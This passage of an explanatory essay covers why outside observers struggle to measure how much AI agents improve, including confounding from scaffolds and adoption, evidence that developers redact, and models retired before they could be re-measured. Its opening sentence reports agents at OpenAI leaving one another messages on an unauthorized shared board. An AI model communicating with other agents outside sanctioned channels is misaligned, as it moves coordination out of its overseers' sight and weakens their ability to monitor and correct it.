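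According to Stratechery, agents at OpenAI left one another messages on an unauthorized shared board in mid-2026. This case shows that agents can use one another's notes outside a designed experiment, but it doesn't show how much capability they gained by doing so.

### What observation cannot separate

Someone who sees only released systems cannot tell whether an improvement came from a better scaffold or from a model that has learned to use the scaffold. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests, writes that it cannot precisely quantify how much scaffold design and model capability each contributed to its results with long budgets.

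Outsiders cannot always tell whether agents have become more capable or are just being used more. If a million people install an agent in the same month, the amount of work that agents do will jump even if the best agent is no better than before. Conversely, a company may use a real improvement internally for months before the public sees it. The most useful evidence is often confidential. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

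Small jumps are beyond the reach of these records altogether, because they disappear in the error on any single measurement.

The missing rows of the earlier table also become harder to fill over time, because they require old models, which companies withdraw. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were not worth the effort, some were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed significant changes to the scaffold before they could use its tools.
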